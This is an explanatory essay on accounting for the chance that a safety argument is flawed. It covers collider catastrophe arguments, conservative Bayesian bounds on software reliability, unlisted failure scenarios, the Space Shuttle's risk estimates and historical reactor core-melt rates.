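An engineer who is 95% confident in a safety argument still has to decide how much risk the other 5% adds. If the argument is wrong, the system may still be safe, or it may be far more dangerous than calculated.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the argument being sound. The report gives an estimate of P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but a decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of X whether or not the argument is sound.

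The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, and these cases exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), and the same rule applies to not-A. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

The report estimates only the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues suppose that each of these chances is one in 1,000. The added risk is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. It would remain even if the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible.

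The correction matters most when the calculated probability is very low. An extra 0.001% doubles a risk of 0.001%, but it turns a risk of 10% into 10.001%, which would rarely change a decision.

### Errors in theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues consider the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty too crude for judging whether an argument is sound, because it omits calculation errors and failures of the underlying science. They divide soundness into three conditions.

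| Condition | What it requires | A historical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (T) | The background science is accurate enough for the purpose | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating |
| Model (M) | The analyst has applied the theory to the case adequately | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 |
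| Calculation (C) | The analyst has worked out the model's results correctly | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric |

If calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds, the chance that the argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

To gauge these probabilities, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

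None of these figures comes from a reactor PRA, which is usually checked more than a biomedical paper. Many rounding errors also change nothing important. The figures still make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one in a million chance of being flawed, but we can't tell from them whether the chance for a particular PRA is 0.1% or 10%.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to two machines that some people feared could destroy the Earth. At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, they worried that collisions might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and calculated from the survival of stars that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each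 step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, observers would exist only on planets that had escaped them. Their corrected argument still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not-A) may be far below 1.

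For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory, Ord and colleagues started from an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that limit allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the safety report.

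A much smaller calculated risk would not have changed this conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who analysed the black hole risk spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level the first term is negligible, and the remaining risk comes from the second.

In 2008 the LHC had an ordinary industrial accident, unrelated to black holes, in which helium escaped from its cooling system. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that the way the helium escaped was outside the range of accidents the engineers had considered credible. The accident shows that a risk model can be wrong even at a laboratory with many physicists.

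### How much doubt can a reactor's margin absorb?

The same identity works for average frequencies. Take the reactor from the NRC examples, with a calculated core damage frequency of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Assume, purely for illustration, that the frequency would be 10⁻³ if the model were wrong, and let *d* be the probability that it is wrong. The plant reaches the limit when:

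3.0 × 10⁻⁵ × (1 − *d*) + 10⁻³ × *d* = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵

This gives *d* = (2.0 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (9.7 × 10⁻⁴), or about 2.1%. An engineer who is 97% confident in the model would have 3% doubt, which is too much for the plant to pass.

The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions and for a plant with a calculated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is low enough to qualify for the NRC's most lenient regime.

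| Frequency if the model is wrong | Doubt that uses up the margin at 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Doubt that uses up the margin at 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 47% |
| 10⁻³ | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 10⁻² | 0.20% | 0.45% |

In the last two rows, cutting the calculated frequency to a sixth only about doubles the tolerable chance that the argument is wrong. Even a calculated frequency of zero would raise the 2.1% to only 5%. A large calculated margin protects well against modest errors in the model, but the risk from serious errors depends more on how likely they are and how unsafe the plant would then be than on the size of the margin.

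An analyst has to decide what this doubt, *d*, covers. If the PRA already gives weight to several rival models, *d* should include only the chance that none of them is correct, to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice.

### A bound that assumes the worst

Software engineers face the same problem when they are not certain of a claim about a program's reliability. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) assume the worst case if the claim is wrong, so they don't have to estimate what would happen.

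They consider a protection system that should act when something demands it, such as software that shuts down a reactor. An expert claims that its probability of failure on demand is at most *y*, and has a doubt of *x* about that claim. The expert says nothing else. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts all the confidence, 1 − *x*, on a failure probability of exactly *y*, and all the doubt, *x*, on a system that always fails. The average is:

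*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Setting P(X|not-A) to 1 in Ord and colleagues' identity gives the highest probability of failure consistent with the expert's statement.

The bound requires very high confidence. Suppose an engineer wants to use a failure probability of 10⁻³ in a plant's safety case and supports it with a stricter claim of 10⁻⁴. The doubt about the stricter claim, *x*, must satisfy *x* + 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁴*x* ≤ 10⁻³, so *x* can be at most about 0.0009, and the engineer needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would still require 99.90% confidence, because the final figure can never be smaller than the doubt.

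When British regulators assessed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, its protection software was originally supposed to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this figure, and a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall that at one stage people seemed to reason that they could treat the second figure as true because they were reasonably confident in the first. It was never clear how confident the assessors were, and "reasonably confident" does not normally mean 99.91%. Statistical tests after the plant was licensed did support the figure of 1 in 1,000.

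### What failure-free operation adds

Once the system has worked even once, the worst case can no longer be a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues therefore look for the failure probability, *z*, that worsens the estimate most after *n* successes in a row. A very high *z* is no longer believable after those successes, and a very low *z* does little harm. The worst value is about one failure in two demands after one success, and about one in 50 after 50 successes.

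Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the bound:

[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] ÷ [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. It uses only the beliefs an expert is willing to state and fills in the rest as pessimistically as those beliefs and the evidence allow. The table shows the results for a claim of 0.0005.

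| Successes in a row | Bound with 90% initial confidence | Bound with 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The bound falls quickly at first, but it can go below the original claim only if the expert also thinks the system may have no faults at all. If the expert with 99% confidence gives the system a 50% probability of having no faults, 1,000 successes lower the bound to about 0.0002. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple, formally checked program might be perfect than that a complicated one fails extremely rarely.

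For a new aircraft or reactor, the upper bound on early risk can be far higher than the claimed risk. In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) describe a system with a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁶ per mission and 90% confidence in the claim. The upper bound for the first mission is about 0.1. Their *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024) uses a less extreme worst case, in which the accident probability could be no worse than 10⁻³. With a claim of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the bound is then about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the claim.

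Safe operation then lowers the bound slowly. With 80% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵, it takes about 1,000 missions without an accident to reach 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that engineers who start out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure after the first *n*. Relying on operating experience therefore suits systems that operators can introduce a few at a time, because a small fleet's record can justify a larger fleet.

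An accident-free record is much less reassuring for reactors, because even a dangerous reactor rarely has an accident. Suppose there is a 2.1% chance that the example reactor's model is wrong, and that the core damage frequency would then be 10⁻³ per year. Forty years without core damage would reduce that chance only to about 2.0%. Evidence from other reactors would help more, which raises the separate question of how often safety analyses have turned out to be wrong.

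The method also assumes that the demands resemble those in real use, that someone notices every failure, and that one result does not affect the chance of another. Any of these assumptions may fail. Salako and Zhao (2022) show how to include doubt about the independence of the tests in the bound itself. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, with this doubt included, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, because it suggests that the tests were repeating one another. This does not happen if the system might be free of faults. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, adds that systems and their surroundings normally change, so past successes may have come from a somewhat different system.

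### When a second argument helps

A second argument that would still hold if the first failed also reduces the added risk. Giddings and Mangano give three such layers of argument in their analysis of black holes at the LHC. They first argue that any black hole would decay at once. If black holes did not decay, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made at the collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and current physics suggests they could not. If they did lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues regard this as a good example of how to bound a risk, although each argument has weaknesses.

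In the reactor example, suppose the owner adds a second argument, based on a cooling system that the PRA does not credit, that the core damage frequency is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the PRA is wrong. If both arguments fail, the frequency is 10⁻³, as before. How much the second argument helps depends on how likely it is to hold when the PRA is wrong.

| Chance that the second argument holds if the PRA is wrong | Average frequency if the PRA is wrong | Doubt about the PRA that uses up the margin |
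|---|---|---|
| No second argument | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 20% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |

If both arguments assume that the site never floods, a flood would invalidate both. The 20% row could then be more accurate, even though an engineer might be 90% confident in the second argument when judging it alone.

A modest backup claim can still be valuable. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that regulators like to see such claims even though they would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. A backup claim lowers the risk bound when operation begins, but stops helping once the system has a long enough operating record.

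Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied shared assumptions in an idealised software example. The claim was a failure probability below 10⁻³. One leg of the argument was a series of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other was a formal verification that the program met its specification. The test results would be misleading if the oracle, which judges whether each result is correct, was wrong, as would the verification if the specification was wrong. Littlewood and Wright assigned probabilities to these errors and calculated the doubt that remained after both legs succeeded.

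With one set of assumed beliefs, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%. Using both reduced the doubt to 4.5%, which is still about three times the 1.4% that an engineer would get by multiplying the two doubts. In another case, the expert was 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle, but thought that if either was wrong, the other had a 50% chance of being wrong too. Verification alone left a doubt of 12%. Testing alone left 7.4%, and adding verification reduced that only to 6.2%.

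The effect can be much larger if a wrong specification also leads to wrong judgements of test results. Littlewood and Wright also considered a case in which verification never makes mistakes when the specification is correct, but the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle, the means of judging test results, is always right when the specification is wrong, the final doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, about 450 times as much. This could happen if testers work out the expected results from the faulty specification.

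Good results can even reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert begins 99.6% sure of the claim, then sees 17,921 tests without a failure and becomes only 67% sure. The expert had expected a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, which would satisfy the claim but should have produced about seven failures. A faulty oracle could have missed them, so the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. They take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would lead to this. Still, suspiciously good results give a reviewer reason to check how the testers would have recognised a failure.

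### Is the added risk invented?

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not-A) is the hardest part of their formula to estimate. A critic could object that analysts who don't know how their argument might fail can't know how dangerous the failure would be, so any number they choose is made up. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a talk on autonomous vehicles, Strigini (2021) rejects the advice "don't make up numbers!", reportedly heard from people who would rather invest in good design and hazard analysis.

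One reply is that leaving the term out also assumes a number, because a regulator who uses the calculated frequency unchanged treats the plant as equally safe whether the model is right or wrong. That is rarely plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and argues that people have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

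These replies justify asking what the missing number would have to be, but not rejecting a plant because of one analyst's guess. In the reactor example, lowering the frequency assumed for a wrong model from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ raises the tolerable doubt from 2.1% to 29%, and two careful analysts could easily disagree about that frequency by a factor of ten. It is safer to work out which combinations of doubt and frequency would exceed the limit and ask whether anyone has evidence against them. Strigini's group proposes replacing some of the guesses by studying how often, and how badly, past safety claims were wrong.

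The worst-case bound doesn't require a guess, but it is not an estimate of the risk. Like a bounding analysis in a PRA, it is sufficient by itself only if the worst case is tolerable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written about the first collider, adds that a bound too high to reassure on its own can still support a case when combined with other arguments.

An error in the argument might also mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for a reactor with a calculated risk of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, where a PRA full of pessimistic assumptions could overstate the risk. P(X|not-A) must average over errors in both directions, so an analyst who considers only errors that understate the risk will set it too high.

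### Can bare doubt veto everything?

Every argument has some chance of being wrong, but under this method that chance does not count against an activity when avoiding the activity seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues discuss someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can disprove this, but there is no plausible way for it to happen, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. The risks do not cancel out for a reactor, because there are known ways for its core to melt, and a reactor that never starts up cannot have that accident.

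Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million still puts the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate, so doubt about their method reduces the increase in estimated risk but doesn't eliminate it.

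For engineering, the first flight is the more practical worry. If regulators treated a bound of 0.1 as the actual risk, they would ground every new aircraft. Strigini's group instead wants regulators to acknowledge the doubt and reduce it with backup arguments, close monitoring and gradual deployment, which good regulators already require for other reasons. The group also considers why people treat an approved claim as simply true. Doing so is easier, few officials want to defend "gambling with people's lives", and people who accept that accidents have a probability are often uneasy about uncertainty over that probability. The group suggests that the pretence may even prevent some kinds of corruption, perhaps because people could bargain over an explicit figure for doubt.

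A regulator could add a fixed allowance for human error to every PRA. The NRC already does this on a small scale by setting a minimum probability for combined operator mistakes. But the NRC's guidelines are meant to be compared with calculated means, which usually omit this allowance. An allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year would bring the example reactor to its limit with no new information about the plant. The regulator would then have to decide whether the limit had already been set low enough to allow for such errors.

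## Can the rate of unlisted failures be estimated from experience?

Past surprises are the obvious evidence for deciding how large an allowance for error a risk model needs. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed a way to use them for reactors. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so they would never trust the result, however careful the analysts were. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that every list is incomplete and suggested adding a category, "other", for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. The list is then complete by definition, and the analyst has to assign a frequency to that category.

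The analyst always has one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the "other" category has happened yet at any plant. If one had, analysts would have listed it separately. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using this fact in Bayes' theorem, as an analyst would for a listed accident that has never occurred, but they did not calculate a figure.

### What a clean record can show

The simplest figure comes from the "rule of three". Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same small chance *p* of a failure. The chance of completing all of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that:

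*p* < 3 ÷ *n*

If the true chance were higher than that, they would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, the rule needs no prior opinion from an expert.

| Rate to be ruled out | Experience needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 60,000 reactor-years |
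| 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | 3 million reactor-years |

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in their NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that the world's power reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years of experience by the end of 2012. Even if no unlisted accident had happened in that time, the upper bound on the frequency of such accidents would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The example reactor from the earlier sections has a calculated frequency of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, so its margin is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of that bound. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, propose that a set of scenarios is comprehensive once the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the verdict on safety. By that test, an accident-free record of this length would not be enough to show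 that the reactor's set of scenarios is comprehensive.

The zero in Kaplan and Garrick's argument is also less informative than it looks, because analysts add each unforeseen accident to the list after it happens. The "other" category would therefore have no accidents on its record even in an industry where every accident came as a surprise. The rule of three works only if engineers finalize the list first and then count every failure that does not appear on it.

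### Counting new kinds of failure

Engineers who have recorded many minor failures can estimate how many kinds they have yet to see. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet of machines has logged 400 anomalies, and 12 types of anomaly have each occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is:

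(types seen once) ÷ (anomalies seen) = 12 ÷ 400 = 3%

This is because an anomaly taken out of the log and treated as the next to arrive would look new only if no other anomaly in the log had the same type, which is true of 12 of the 400, or 3%. If anomalies arrive at 0.02 an hour, new types arrive at 0.02 × 0.03, or 6 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is about one every 1,700 hours.

In the same log of 400 anomalies, 12 types occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen types' combined share is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. An engineer who applied the rule of three to the unseen types, because none of them has occurred, would put that share below 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. This bound is misleading because it ignores the 12 types seen only once, which suggest that others like them remain.

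The method assumes that anomalies arrive independently from a stable mix of types, and that someone notices each one and classifies it consistently. Classification is the weakest point, because the share of anomalies that count as new can range from almost all, if engineers record every small variation as a separate type, to none, if they sort everything into "hardware" and "software". One bad storm may produce thirty anomalies of the same type, which breaks the assumption of independence. The mix also changes whenever engineers fix a fault, move the machines or update the software. Finally, the count of 12 is so small that chance alone could easily have made it 8 or 16, which would give estimates of 2% or 4%.

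Most new anomalies are harmless, so the engineers also need to know what share of new types would be dangerous. Suppose the log contains 40 types, none dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 7.5% of types could still be dangerous, so a new dangerous type could appear as often as about once in 22,000 hours. This rough calculation treats unseen types as no more likely to be dangerous than seen ones, but they may well be more likely, since a rare failure often needs several things to go wrong together.

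### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

The automotive standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera failing to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios directly but have to search for the unknown ones, for example by driving long distances on varied routes or by simulating unusual combinations of traffic and weather. Once they find one, they can change the design or restrict where the vehicle drives.

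Before release, the developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for both listed and unlisted hazardous scenarios, and after release they must keep watching for new ones. They support the argument about unlisted scenarios with evidence of how they searched and how often the search still finds something new.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a full safety case. Developers must define indicators that would show when a specific claim in the case is false, and monitor them while the product is in use. For instance, if a claim depends on the vehicle failing to detect a cyclist in fewer than one in a million encounters, a higher rate disproves the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

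Vehicles suit statistical methods better than reactors do because a fleet produces far more events. Even so, a developer trying to rule out a rate of one death per 100 million miles from unlisted scenarios would need 300 million miles without such a death. A major software update partway through would weaken the evidence from the earlier miles. Developers can learn faster from near misses if near misses and fatal crashes have similar causes.

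### The Space Shuttle's early flights

NASA can compare what people believed about the Space Shuttle's risk with what they concluded later. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that in 1969 NASA's planners hoped to make the Shuttle as safe for its crew as a commercial jet. The following estimates come from Benjamin and colleagues, except the one made just after the 1986 *Challenger* accident, which comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

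| When | How analysts made the estimate | Chance of disaster per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Similar approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| Just after *Challenger* | Contractor's study for NASA | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | First in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after the *Columbia* accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

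NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. Analysts later adjusted the full PRA to represent the vehicle as it was at each launch. According to a news report copied on collectSPACE, a space history site, they found that the Shuttle ended up ten times safer than on its first flight, with a risk of 1 in 90. That implies a risk of about 1 in 9 in 1981, at least a hundred times the 1982 estimate.

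The programme's manager said in the same report that there had been "no way to know at the time". The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 suggests otherwise, since it was within about a factor of four of the later figure of 1 in 9. The flight record didn't rule out a high risk either. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight, and by the rule of three, 24 successes show only that the risk is below about 1 in 8. However, if the risk had stayed at 1 in 9, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 6%, so the later figure may be too high.

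Benjamin and colleagues use the term "unknown and underappreciated" risk, and they class the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents as underappreciated. Engineers knew before the *Challenger* accident that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the *Columbia* accident that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. A rule that admitted only listed hazards would have admitted both hazards, but at far too low a probability.

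To measure the gap, Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the risk without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, the full retrospective risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. By the 87th flight, it was about three times. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the retrospective risk by about 40%, but it later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which caused more debris to strike the orbiter. An estimate from earlier flights would have missed that increase, because it came from a change made after those flights.

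### Adding a margin for surprises

Benjamin and colleagues wanted NASA to allow for such risks before a new system's first flight. They looked at 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Among those with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 launches (28%) failed, compared with a long-run failure rate of about 7%. The risk in the early launch programmes and the Shuttle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and removed each cause of failure.

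From these records they proposed margins, expressed as a multiple of the calculated risk.

| Margin | Typical conditions | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | Mature launch systems |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Early flights of Delta |
| About 2 | Some of the pressures in the next row, but not all | Early flights of Atlas |
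| About 4 | New technology, time pressure, and cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Early flights of the Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with safety well behind cost or schedule | Early flights of Soyuz and Molniya |

A margin of 4 means that the unknown and underappreciated risk is four times the risk calculated in the PRA, so the total is five times the calculated risk. If NASA will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, the calculated risk can be no more than 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues consider a margin of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience.

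These margins are better than none, but each row depends mainly on one or two vehicles. Nobody had made a PRA for the early launchers, so the researchers inferred the known part of the risk from the pattern of failures. They acknowledge that other methods gave quite different starting rates. They also assumed that better technology explained a factor of two in the improvement of aircraft parts and Army equipment, which affects how closely those records agree with the rest.

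Multiplying the calculated risk also means that when engineers halve that risk, the allowance for surprises halves too. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that good fixes often protect against more than one hazard. After the *Columbia* accident, for example, crews scanned the orbiter in space for foam damage, and the scans could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They accept that the reasoning fails when a fix addresses only one narrow scenario. An owner could then claim credit for reducing surprises without having done so.

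A margin also cannot correct a poor analysis. Adding a margin of 4 to the 1982 Shuttle estimate would have raised it to between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below the later figure of 1 in 9. The guidelines apply only to a full PRA that agrees with experience from similar systems.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the missing causes inside the PRA. They add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree, beside the known causes, at any level where engineers have an opinion about the total risk. If known and unknown causes are independent, then:

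total = known + unknown − (known × unknown)

The analyst can rearrange this to find the unknown part. If the PRA gives a failure probability of 0.1 and experience with similar systems suggests 0.3, the probability of failure from unknown causes is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.22. The analyst also estimates what fraction of the total risk the PRA has captured, and uses the PRA's result to revise the estimate of the total.

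This version of the "other" category can show which subsystems probably contain most of the undiscovered faults, and its estimate can be reduced as the system operates successfully. But the unknown part is calculated by subtracting the PRA's result from an overall judgement of the risk. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers usually have grounds for such a judgement. For instance, launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than about one in 500. Engineers have little basis for this judgement when no closely similar system exists.

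### How many reactor accidents have there been?

For a reactor, the comparable systems are other reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents that melted a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is three in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one in 20,000 for American reactors, so the observed rate was about four times the prediction. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate at that point was ten times the prediction.

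They also ask which accidents the 1975 study could have covered. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening, and the study had not included this in its estimate for emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet model. Only Fukushima, where a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defences, came from a known type of risk, and one such accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. Kaplan and Garrick needed this kind of count for their argument. With the list fixed in 1975, two accidents fall in the "other" category, a rate of roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

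Other analysts count differently. Siu and colleagues compare several estimates made after Fukushima, including two by Cochran, one by Kaiser, and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence.

| Analysis | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | 11, including early and experimental reactors | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran (2012) | 6, with Fukushima as three | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
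| Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) | 4: Chernobyl, and Fukushima as three | 14,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁴, which they lowered to 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser (2012) | 3, with Fukushima as one | Not stated in the comparison | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| American reactors only | 1: Three Mile Island | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Rose and Sweeting used past core-melt accidents to estimate a rate of one in 3,704 reactor-years, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which is in the middle of this range.

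The result depends heavily on how the Fukushima meltdowns are counted. If the true rate everywhere were 5 × 10⁻⁵, as predicted in 1975, the expected number of accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 0.75. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, which is suspicious but possible, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000. The second figure treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. It is right to count them as one event when estimating how often such disasters begin and as three when estimating how many cores melt.

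The gap has since narrowed a little, because reactors ran for roughly another 4,000 reactor-years in the decade after 2012 without a core melt. Counting three accidents, the rate is now about one per 6,400 reactor-years.

Analysts have also found large omissions without a meltdown to reveal them. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led them to develop detailed fire models. Later, a French study showed that the risk while a reactor is at low power or shut down could, in some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power. Siu and colleagues reasonably present these as examples of how PRAs improve, but the examples are also evidence that competent analysts once left out contributions about as large as the total they had calculated.

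### Can anyone know a reactor's accident rate?

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) argues that no amount of care could make a reactor's calculated accident rate trustworthy. Engineers know how reliable a car is because they can count breakdowns. Reactors are too few and too varied for that, so engineers have to calculate the accident rate from tests and theories of how the parts behave. The claimed rate is so low that even a small error in those tests or theories would matter. Downer and Ramana add that if engineers do not fully understand how a reactor could fail, they also could not have designed it to prevent every failure.

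Their example is the AP1000, an American reactor design whose emergency cooling system uses gravity and convection and can run for a time without external power. Its maker calculated a rate of one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 7 million reactor-years without an accident. The cooling system does without many pumps and valves that could fail, but it also departs from designs with decades of operating experience.

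The argument is a strong reason not to treat one in 2.4 million as a measured fact, but it is weaker evidence that reactors are dangerous. Engineers can make a bridge much stronger than necessary without knowing its exact chance of collapse, and a reactor may likewise be safer than anyone can prove. Downer and Ramana also write that accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. That is true if the prediction is one in a million years, but that figure applies mostly to new designs with little operating history. Accidents have been four to ten times as frequent as the 1975 prediction.

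Siu and colleagues object that the worldwide estimates treat all reactors as interchangeable. Calculated core damage frequencies for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20, and plants elsewhere have different designs, sites and regulators. Owners have also changed their plants after each accident and in response to PRAs. The NRC has found that operating data broadly agree with PRA figures where failures are common enough to count, as with individual components. This agreement is good evidence for the parts of a model that analysts have included, but it can't be used to identify what they left out.

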